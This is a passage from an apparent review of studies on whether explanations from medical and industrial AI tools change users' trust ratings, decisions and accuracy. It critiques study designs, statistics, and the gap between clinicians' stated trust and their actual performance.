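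### What people can compare

The design of the experiments probably explains another part of the difference. If a doctor has only seen the AI's result without an explanation and is asked how confident they feel using the system, they might compare it with the hospital's other software and give it a 4. If the same doctor had used a version with a chart ten minutes earlier, they might give the same plain version a 3 because it would seem to lack something by comparison.

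This could have affected the blood-products study even though the researchers varied the order. If they balanced the order evenly, about two thirds of the clinicians had already seen an explanation before they used the plain version. Its usability score of 60.3 may therefore be lower than it would be in a hospital that had offered only that version. Varying the order spreads such effects across the versions but does not remove them. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* notes that within-person designs can only control for order effects, and that eliminating them requires a between-person design.

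People who answer the same questions about a plain result, a chart, and a chart with a paragraph may also guess that the study is about explanations. They may then rate the explained versions higher out of politeness, or because they assume that more information must be better.

Using a within-person design may have little effect on the results. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a within-person study of automated nuclear systems, cites work by Mummolo and Peterson that found little sign of participants adjusting their answers to suit the researchers, and a comparison by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which within-person and between-person designs gave similar results. But Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, review experiments in economics and psychology and find that the two designs sometimes agree and sometimes don't. The designs may give different results for on-screen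 explanations, because the difference between versions is so easy to see.

The breast-cancer and foetal-age experiments are more direct evidence against the idea that within-person designs favour explanations. Both presented the versions in order of increasing explanation, which should have made the researchers' interest easy to guess. Yet trust didn't rise in either experiment, so any wish to please the researchers seems to have had little effect.

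A better account is that comparison strengthens people's opinion of an explanation, whether good or bad. The plain version looks worse to people who have used an explanation they liked. People who find the explanation confusing can tell that they were better off without it, whereas those who had used only the confusing version might blame the task or themselves. On this account, within-person designs tend to produce larger differences in ratings in either direction, and they favour explanations only when people like them. Some people may also repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would make the differences smaller.

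Within-person studies are also more likely to find a statistically significant result when the true effect is the same. Clifford and colleagues found standard errors 20% to 58% lower than in comparable between-person designs. If an explanation raises usefulness ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 24 people in each of two groups would detect this about one time in six. An experiment in which 63 people each rated both versions would detect it about two times in three, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings. Differences in design and sample size could therefore explain some of the contrast between "clearly higher" and "within chance" in the table, even if people reacted the same way.

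This cannot be the only reason, because the estimated differences also vary in size. The intensive-care clinicians' gain of 0.83 points is about four times the radiologists' 0.21, on scales of the same length. But the intensive-care study also used a different kind of explanation and a different task, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from letting people compare versions.

A comparison can be unfair even when participants see several versions of a tool. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional sleep scorers marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings with black-box and explainable AI. They strongly favoured explanations, and seven were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. When they used the AI to check their own scoring, explanations improved their median performance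 by about 30% over the black-box version.

However, every scorer saw the explanations with one patient's recording and worked without them on another's. In the checking task, the AI detected 95% of the disturbances in the recording with explanations and 85% of those in the other, so some of the advantage may have come from better AI output. The scorers were also probably more open to AI than their colleagues, because many experts had declined to take part, mainly out of concern that AI would replace them or that their knowledge would become public.

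Researchers could measure how comparing versions affects ratings by randomly assigning some clinicians to a single version and others to several, with the same tool, patients and questions. Studies that vary the order already allow a rough form of this test if people rate each version before seeing the next, because researchers can compare the ratings each person gave to the first version they saw. In the blood-products study, this would leave about 21 clinicians per version and a margin of error of roughly ±0.6 standard deviations. That is precise enough to check the gain of 1.3 standard deviations in trust from the fullest version, but not the gain of 0.5 in usability from SHAP alone. The researchers published their full data, so others could try this. The breast-cancer and foetal-age experiments do not allow this check, because everyone in them saw the plain version first.

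## Whether clinicians' ratings match what they do

In the blood-products study, surgical clinicians trusted the AI much more when they saw explanations, but their orders changed little. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had warned of this kind of mismatch in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). They ran two online experiments and a think-aloud study. People's stated trust in an AI, or preference for it, did not predict how well they made decisions with it. Neither did results from a popular substitute task in which people guess what the AI will decide.

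If the same holds for clinicians, a hospital could pick the version of a tool that its staff like best and get worse decisions. Several experiments recorded clinicians' opinions along with what they prescribed, where they looked or how many cases they got right.

### Drug doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 patient descriptions on a computer under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, and the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation showed which facts about the patient had most influenced the AI's recommendation.

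The table shows how far the average dose moved, in either direction, from the doses doctors chose without advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90* | 0.05* |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85* | 0.05* |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but explaining the advice had no measurable additional effect. A modest effect is still possible. The gap between plain and explained advice was 5 ml an hour, with a margin of error of about ±40 ml an hour if the published spreads describe differences among the 24 patients in the experiment.

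Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been, from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave them an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

The result gives some reason to doubt self-reports, but the researchers measured how closely doctors followed the AI by comparing their final doses with the AI's. A doctor who would have chosen nearly the same dose anyway therefore counts as following the AI closely, even if the explanation had no influence. A better test would compare how closely each doctor followed the AI with and without explanations, then check whether the difference was larger for doctors who rated the explanations more useful. But with 16 patients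 spread over four conditions, each doctor would contribute only about four decisions to each side of that comparison.

The researchers suggest several reasons why adding explanations did not increase the AI's influence. The doctors who were going to follow its advice may have done so without an explanation, or the explanations may have been too basic. Some doctors commented that the factors the AI listed did not seem physiologically plausible. Such a doctor could reasonably accept a sensible dose but give its explanation a low rating, so the rating would reflect their opinion of the explanation rather than of the dose they prescribed.

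### Where doctors looked

A 2024 study by Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors' ratings of AI explanations matched their attention to them. Nineteen intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. The AI gave both safe and unsafe recommendations, each with four explanations.

These doctors liked the explanations much more, rating them 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. The panel of past cases averaged only 1.4. But for each of the four explanations, doctors' ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at it.

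The researchers also wanted to see whether doctors turn to explanations when the advice is unsafe. Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors probably recognized a strange dose without needing to read why the AI had chosen it.

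The study was too small to settle either question. The researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations between safe and unsafe advice. With 19 people, a correlation must also exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and the study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in four.

Noise in the measurements makes a real link even harder to find:

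observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between finding explanations useful and using them is 0.5, a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, and a behavioural measure based on a few patients has a reliability of 0.4. The expected correlation between the two measures is then 0.24. A study with 86 doctors would detect it about three times in five, and one with 19 doctors about one time in six. So the lack of a correlation in either study is weaker evidence against self-reports than it may seem, especially in the eye-tracking study.

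Neither study shows whether explanations improved treatment. The time a doctor spends looking at a chart doesn't show whether it helped, because a long look may mean the chart is confusing and a short one may mean its message is clear. Following the AI's advice can't be counted as a success either, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. However, the simulated ward included some advice that the researchers had designed to be unsafe. Doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 mcg per kg per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04, although the unsafe recommendations were presumably further from a normal dose to begin with.

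### Less trust but more agreement

In an experiment on diagnosing strep throat, clinicians' stated trust and their decisions moved in opposite directions. For *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Participants saw a patient's symptoms and a photograph of the throat, then decided whether the patient had strep.

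For the first four patients, everyone had the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist that estimates the risk of strep from age, fever, cough and signs in the throat and neck. For the next four, they had an AI's diagnosis with one of three kinds of supporting information: the AI's general accuracy figures, a chart of how much features such as redness and pus had contributed to the diagnosis, or similar and contrasting cases.

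| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature chart | AI with example cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Participants trusted the AI less than the checklist with the first two kinds of information, and about as much with example cases. But all three groups agreed with the AI far more often than with the checklist. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the AI's advice can influence clinicians who consciously feel they don't trust it.

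The comparison with the checklist exaggerates this contrast. The AI labeled each case positive or negative, while the checklist gave a risk of 11–17% for patients who had strep and 5–10% for those who didn't. The researchers counted a participant as disagreeing with the checklist if they answered "negative" to a risk of 11–17%, though many people would consider that a correct reading of the number. Clinicians may also trust the checklist in large part because medical organizations endorse it and clinicians have used it for years.

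Comparing the three AI groups avoids these problems. Participants who saw example cases agreed with the AI 13 percentage points more often than those who saw the feature chart. This difference was statistically significant, but trust did not differ reliably between the groups. Because the AI's diagnosis was always correct, participants who agreed with it more often were also right more often, yet their trust ratings alone would not have been enough to identify which version led to better diagnoses. Of the three AI versions, the feature chart had the highest average rating for understanding and the lowest agreement, although the differences in understanding could be due to chance.

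Stated trust did correspond to how clinicians used confirmatory tests. The two groups that trusted the AI less than the checklist also sent significantly more patients without strep for a test. They seem to have accepted the AI's diagnosis as a best guess but wanted a laboratory to check it. For a remote clinic trying to avoid unnecessary visits, that reluctance to rely on the AI alone matters as much as whether clinicians agree with its diagnosis.

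The experiment cannot show whether adding explanations raised or lowered trust, because no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone. It also provides no evidence about overreliance, because the researchers wrote the AI's answers and all of them were correct.

### When helpfulness ratings tracked improvement

The foetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues is the main evidence that ratings can be informative. Adding explanations to the AI's estimates made no clear difference, on average, to the ten clinicians' errors, but six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

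Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful after using them also improved more, with a correlation of 0.74. With only ten clinicians, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the link could be weak or very strong. The researchers found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues infer that the clinicians knew when explanations were helping or hindering them. Alternatively, clinicians who liked the explanations may have followed the AI more, which would have improved their estimates because the AI was more accurate than they were. Its average error was 9.4 days, while the clinicians' was 14.3 days even when they had its estimates and explanations.

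Two clinicians fit this second account well. One wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's output. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third clinician doesn't fit. Their error also fell by 7.1 days, but they agreed with the AI on only 37% of images, up from 29%.

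If the AI performed poorly, it would matter whether clinicians' ratings mainly reflect how much an explanation helps them or how willing they are to follow the AI. In the first case, the ratings would be low. In the second, the clinicians who gave the highest ratings would make the biggest mistakes.

With explanations, the clinicians failed to move towards a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one, so overreliance was not their main problem. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, although neither their trust in the AI nor their accuracy had clearly improved. The researchers note that some clinicians may have felt more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

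### Skin diagnoses by doctors and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. They separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. This is the study DHInsights reported on.

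Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The basic version gave a diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The other three added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis and asked it to give reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

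Members of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed with the AI, in percentage points.

| | Basic | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
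| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and hurt the most when it was wrong, which suggests that they made people more willing to follow the AI whatever it said. Their 2.9-point advantage over the basic version across all images could be due to chance, and it depends on how often the AI is right. A written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time.

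The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in each image from hundreds of possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The basic version added 25.8 points and the version with written explanations added 17.7, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and written explanations, by about 3 points out of 100. The basic version produced the largest gain in accuracy but no significant rise in confidence. Judging the tools by confidence would therefore have favoured the versions that seemed to help physicians least.

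Written explanations made the physicians' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI. This benefit persisted on images where the AI was wrong, but among the public, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also report that the AI's wrong suggestions barely changed physicians' accuracy, which they take as evidence that physicians resisted its mistakes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right only about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A physician could also replace a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate.

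The researchers offer better evidence from 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. However, among physicians who saw written explanations, this pattern was 19 percentage points more common when the AI's suggestion came before their own diagnosis than when it came after. Experience may therefore protect doctors best when they have to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

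The researchers also had participants rate the AI's trustworthiness and the quality of its explanations. Members of the public who gave the AI higher ratings on four statements about trust were slightly more accurate overall, including on decisions they made without it. The difference came from harmless moles, where each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with 1.6 points more accuracy. On melanomas, the relationship was slightly negative and could be due to chance. Perhaps people who trusted the AI were more inclined to call a mole harmless, which would raise their accuracy on harmless moles without making them better at spotting cancer.

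Two studies of dermatologists suggest that higher trust in AI can accompany better performance but doesn't guarantee it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations too. The explanations named features that doctors use to recognize melanoma and marked where they appeared. They raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as one in which explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations raised accuracy compared with the AI's diagnosis alone (p = 0.013).

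### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The clearest example of equal ratings with unequal results comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three had advice from GPT-4, already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025.

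The simplest version gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A second version listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a third explained one diagnosis step by step. The table shows the share of cases in which radiologists' answers matched the AI's diagnosis. For the version with five diagnoses, this means the first one listed.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
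|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis correct (of 20) | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
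| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy by 7.2 points compared with a single diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and by 9.7 points compared with the list of five diagnoses. Yet the three groups rated the AI's support as about equally helpful. A hospital relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the reasoning to the list, although radiologists with the list followed the AI's wrong first choice more than twice as often.

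Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning works by helping doctors judge when the AI is wrong. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with either the reasoning or a single diagnosis. They also didn't seem to check the reasoning closely, since they followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong and 91% when it was right.

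Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than it did in the plain version. If radiologists follow nine out of ten correct diagnoses, that extra case could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. The researchers also looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

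The cases in that check were fairly easy, which left less room for improvement: radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right. Another analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds instead, its advantage over a single diagnosis was no longer statistically significant. The format probably matters somewhat, but how much is uncertain.

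### Why ratings and performance can part

Clinicians in these experiments mostly rated a tool without knowing which of their answers were right. A member of the public who saw 12 skin images with written explanations might have found all 12 convincing, including the two that were wrong, and so would have had no reason to rate the tool lower for its mistakes. Clinicians often face the same problem in ordinary work, because the true diagnosis may arrive weeks later or go to a different doctor.

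A general rating also averages over all the cases a person has seen, while the harm from an explanation may come from very few of them. For example, an explanation might save effort on 95 patients but make a serious error more persuasive on the other five. It could deserve a high score for convenience and still be dangerous. A questionnaire that people fill in once, after the last case, cannot capture this. Gomez and colleagues did ask about trust and understanding after every patient, but their AI made no mistakes, so the ratings could not reflect any.

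Well-written explanations add to the difficulty because they are easy to take in. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers have to interpret a heatmap and carefully compare similar images, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete story. Once the text mentions an irregular border, a reader may look back at an ambiguous mole and see one. The image then seems to confirm the explanation, which may raise the reader's confidence and their opinion of the tool.

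Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports Xu's view that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while members of the public use it to form an opinion. If so, doctors may give an explanation a low rating because it conflicts with their diagnosis, while laypeople may rate one highly only because it was easy to follow.

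Ratings can also reflect how willing people are to follow the AI, and such ratings match performance only while the AI is more accurate than its users. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of patients correctly alone and uses an AI that is right 90% of the time. An explanation that persuades the doctor to follow every suggestion raises the doctor's accuracy to 90%, and the doctor rates it highly. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy drops to 70%, the same explanation lowers the doctor's accuracy to 70%. The doctor may not notice for months and could keep giving the explanation the same rating.

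### What ratings can still show

Ratings are most useful for finding out what people want and are willing to use. Clinicians may refuse a tool that would improve their work, and accuracy scores don't measure this reluctance. In the foetal-age study, the AI's estimates cut clinicians' average error by a third, but their agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it (p = 0.046).

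Ratings can also show what would change clinicians' minds. The 86 intensive care doctors thought seeing other doctors' doses alongside the AI's would be more useful (2.98 for doctors in training and 2.39 for senior doctors) than the explanations (2.22 and 1.97). They also said that evidence from randomized trials would influence their use of an AI system more than observational evidence would. One sonographer similarly wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Developers might gain more acceptance from clinicians like these by publishing a good trial than by adding more explanations.

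*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* presents its results as a sign that dermatologists are willing to adopt explainable systems. That is a reasonable use of trust ratings, but willingness to adopt a tool is an opinion, and it can rest on a mistaken belief about what the tool does. If doctors adopt such a system because they assume that explanations make them more accurate, someone has to test that assumption.

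Low ratings and written comments can be helpful even in small studies, because they point to specific faults. Intensive care doctors gave the panel of past cases a score of 1.4, which is a good reason to redesign or remove it. Sonographers' complaints that highlighted areas were unrelated to the scan are a good reason to do the same with the highlighting. High ratings are harder to interpret, because people may give them to an explanation that is clear, familiar or merely well written.

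Researchers could learn more from ratings by collecting them for each case and including some cases where the AI is wrong. If clinicians rate explanations lower on those cases, low ratings can help identify the AI's errors, even if the average rating is a poor guide to accuracy. The same data would show whether the clinicians who find explanations most convincing are also the ones who follow the AI when it is wrong.

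## Interviews, opinion surveys and tools in daily use

Companies often decide whether a tool needs explanations by asking the staff who will use it. Their answers can help designers a lot, but most of these staff have never used the tool, and few have tried it both with and without explanations.

### What factory staff asked for

Heider and colleagues questioned a full team of 11 production planners at a large manufacturer in Germany. The company was about to replace the planners' simple planning program, whose schedules they corrected by hand every day. The 31-question form covered two tasks for the new tool: repairing a schedule when a delivery fails to arrive, and planning the job order for the coming days.

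Six of the 11 planners would not trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight would not trust a newly planned one. None would have trusted the tool's new schedules just because it had a good track record at repairs. One rejected the idea, three wanted a description of each new schedule, and seven wanted both a description and an explanation of how the software had found the schedule.

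Eight planners wanted the tool to justify any schedule that broke a planning rule. Eight also liked the idea of tables, while only two chose graphs. Nine wanted information about how the software searches for a schedule to be short enough for a tooltip, the small box that appears when the pointer rests on an item. Yet eight asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, which would hardly fit in a tooltip. Requesting information on a questionnaire takes little effort, so people can ask for more than they would have time to read.

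Heider and colleagues conclude that explainability is "without doubt a hard requirement", but their evidence shows only that the planners wanted explanations. People who correct a program's schedules every day have good reason to want to check the next program's work. They might want this less if the new schedules rarely needed correcting, but some of the wish would probably remain because the company's databases are incomplete. A schedule that is optimal on paper can therefore be wrong for the factory, and a planner who sees the software's assumptions can catch this. The researchers note that only tests of working versions could settle which explanations help.

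In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) visited eight control-room operators in copper mining and six in paper-pulp making, and gave them a working prototype to react to. The AI forecast copper concentration for the mining operators and pulp quality for the pulp operators. A dashboard ranked the plant's sensors by how much weight the model gave them.

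Most operators did not understand the ranking at first glance. It helped them decide which sensors to look at first, but those who knew little about AI often assumed that a highly ranked factor was a cause. The pulp operators were confused that Kappa, the measure of pulp quality the AI was forecasting, was an important factor in its own forecast. A forecasting model may rely heavily on a measure's recent values, but that does not help an operator looking for a cause. The copper model also used the day of the month, which meant nothing to operators who never work with it.

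The operators wanted to investigate the forecast as they would any change in the plant, by plotting several sensors together and comparing them, but the prototype made them scroll from one sensor to the next and remember the values. They also wanted to give the AI feedback and see what effect it had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a list of important factors was not enough on its own. The Siemens inspectors had an advantage because they could compare each coloured area with a picture of a defect-free board.

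The third industrial study, *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025), examined explainability in the abstract. Fifteen senior staff at an aerospace company sorted 15 cards, each naming a feature of an AI planning tool, by whether the feature would enhance explainability, hinder it or make no difference. They then ranked the cards within each group.

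Twelve of the 15 thought that help sections, error messages with guidance, and consistent results would improve explainability. Most thought technical jargon would hinder it. Much of this is also good design for software without AI.

Morandini and colleagues report that transparency of algorithms was the highest priority. However, each person ranked only the cards they had judged helpful, and eight participants had put the transparency card in the neutral group. Its top rank therefore reflects the views of at most seven people. A manager who read only the headline result might spend money on showing how the algorithm works, even though most of this group thought it would make no difference.

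### What clinicians asked for

In intensive care, staff put accuracy ahead of explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists three factors behind each warning. Participants saw explanations from two methods for each of two patients. The warnings were correct, but the methods gave different factors for one patient and ranked a key factor differently for the other.

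These differences did not worry the participants much as long as the warning was right. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions matter more for trust than accurate explanations.

They also judged usefulness by how well a tool would fit into their work. A junior doctor said that people use the tools that take the least effort. Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. One nurse saw little value in the tool citing a long hospital stay, since staff already know this raises the risk of complications.

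Twelve said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. Doctors might therefore welcome an explanation most when it gives them the least new information. They may find it reassuring to see factors they have already considered, but a factor they had not expected could prevent a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and the user inexperienced, and matter less once people have seen the tool work. That is plausible, but the interviews cannot show a change over time. Each participant gave one interview about a prototype, and the decision-support tools they already knew did not use AI. Only two participants said that clinical experience affects the need for explanations. Participants also supported explanations in general, whereas intensive care doctors in the sepsis-dosing experiment gave low ratings to the explanations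 they saw.

Clinicians can disagree about which kind of explanation they want. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, about four fifths of them nurses. The AI read a patient's admission notes and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Participants saw four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4 | 15 participants' favourite |
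| Words coloured by LIME, a method that removes or alters words and watches how the prediction changes | 12 participants' favourite |
| Three similar past patients | Least preferred for real clinical work |
| Words highlighted by the model's internal attention weights | Nobody's favourite; 21 complained of irrelevant words, such as "of" and "with" |

Participants least wanted to use explanations based on similar patients at work, although more of them thought these increased trust than thought either kind of highlighting did. One participant chose highlights over written text because highlights save time, but said the text gives more depth to someone who has time to read it.

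The popularity of GPT-4's reasons raises a further problem, because GPT-4 did not make the predictions. It received the notes and the predicted outcome, and gave reasons for and against that outcome. Its text could be medically sensible and still misdescribe how the other model reached its prediction. Clinicians in the survey found the text clear and reasonable, but they could not check whether it was true of the model.

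Participants also estimated how much time their favourite explanation would save. Ten of the 15 who chose written reasons expected considerable or significant savings, as did nine of the 12 who chose LIME. These figures are only expectations, because Hou and Wang did not time participants and every version of the tool included an explanation.

### When people who wanted explanations received them

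What people say they want from an AI tool can differ greatly from how they later rate it, as a study of CORONET shows. CORONET helps staff decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) first asked 23 health professionals, mostly doctors, what they expected from such tools. Twenty wanted to know which factors had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was.

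The participants then judged five invented patients using CORONET's recommendation and its severity score from 0 to 3. For another five patients, they also saw a plot of past patients' scores and outcomes, and a SHAP chart. They answered the same questions about the tool after each set.

On average, the explanations made no statistically significant difference to satisfaction, trust, understanding or willingness to use CORONET in practice. Individual answers moved in both directions:

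| Number of participants whose rating was | Higher with explanation | The same | Lower with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Help in making safe decisions | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Reassurance when the tool agreed with them | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Help when they were unsure | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Understanding of why the tool could be wrong | 6 | 13 | 4 |

The explanations came closest to a clear benefit when people were unsure (p = 0.056). This would make sense, because someone who already knows what to do has little use for a list of factors. But some of the change in the table is probably noise, since people who answer the same question twice within 20 minutes often choose a neighbouring number the second time. A group that saw the score alone in both halves would have shown how much noise to expect.

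Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the explanations took extra mental effort, which could account for some of the lower ratings, but they did not measure effort directly. Most participants found the SHAP chart easy to interpret, although 17% had difficulty with the explanation.

The researchers also see signs of confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. When participants' decisions matched the tool's recommendation, the median decision took 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with explanations. When participants went against the tool, the median rose from 61 to 84 seconds with explanations, though this could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this to mean that doctors decide faster when an explanation fits their first thought and may reflect more when it conflicts.

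The fixed order weakens this interpretation. Everyone saw the explanations in the second half, after practising on five patients, and practice alone could have made the easy decisions faster. Responses to the two deliberately wrong recommendations are also ambiguous. Fifteen of the 23 participants wrongly sent a patient home when they saw only the score, and 11 did so with a different patient when they also saw the explanation. Explanations may have helped people resist the error, or the second error may have been easier to spot.

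### What a 91.7% approval rate can establish

Many small surveys ask users only about the version of a tool that gives explanations. In one, reported in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists said that written SHAP reports on heartbeats increased their trust. The paper cites this as part of its evidence that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence".

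The sample is small. Even if these 12 people were a random sample of cardiologists, the 95% interval for the share who would agree would run from about 62% to nearly 100%. The larger problem, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that the paper describes no comparison with the AI's diagnosis alone.

The figure of 91.7% is equally compatible with the report adding very little to cardiologists' trust and with it adding a lot. Suppose 12 other cardiologists had seen the same heartbeats and diagnoses without a report. If ten of them had also said the system increased their trust, the report would have added very little, and most of the increase would have come from diagnoses that looked correct. If only three had said so, the report would have made a large difference.

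The word "increased" in the question calls for a comparison with a version the cardiologists never saw, so they could only guess how they would have felt about it. They may instead have compared the system with having no AI, or with what they expected before the demonstration. The CORONET participants saw both versions, and their average ratings hardly changed.

### A nurse-scheduling tool in daily use

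In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses in eight departments of a hospital in Taiwan in 2023. Managers drew up the shifts by hand from January to June and with the help of an explainable AI tool from July to December.

One part of the tool predicted how much work each nurse could take on, using factors such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime. A separate optimizer then built a schedule that covered every shift and followed the rules on rest, while trying to share unpopular shifts evenly. Nurses could open SHAP explanations related to their own assignments.

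| | By hand | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with transparency (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 4.3 |
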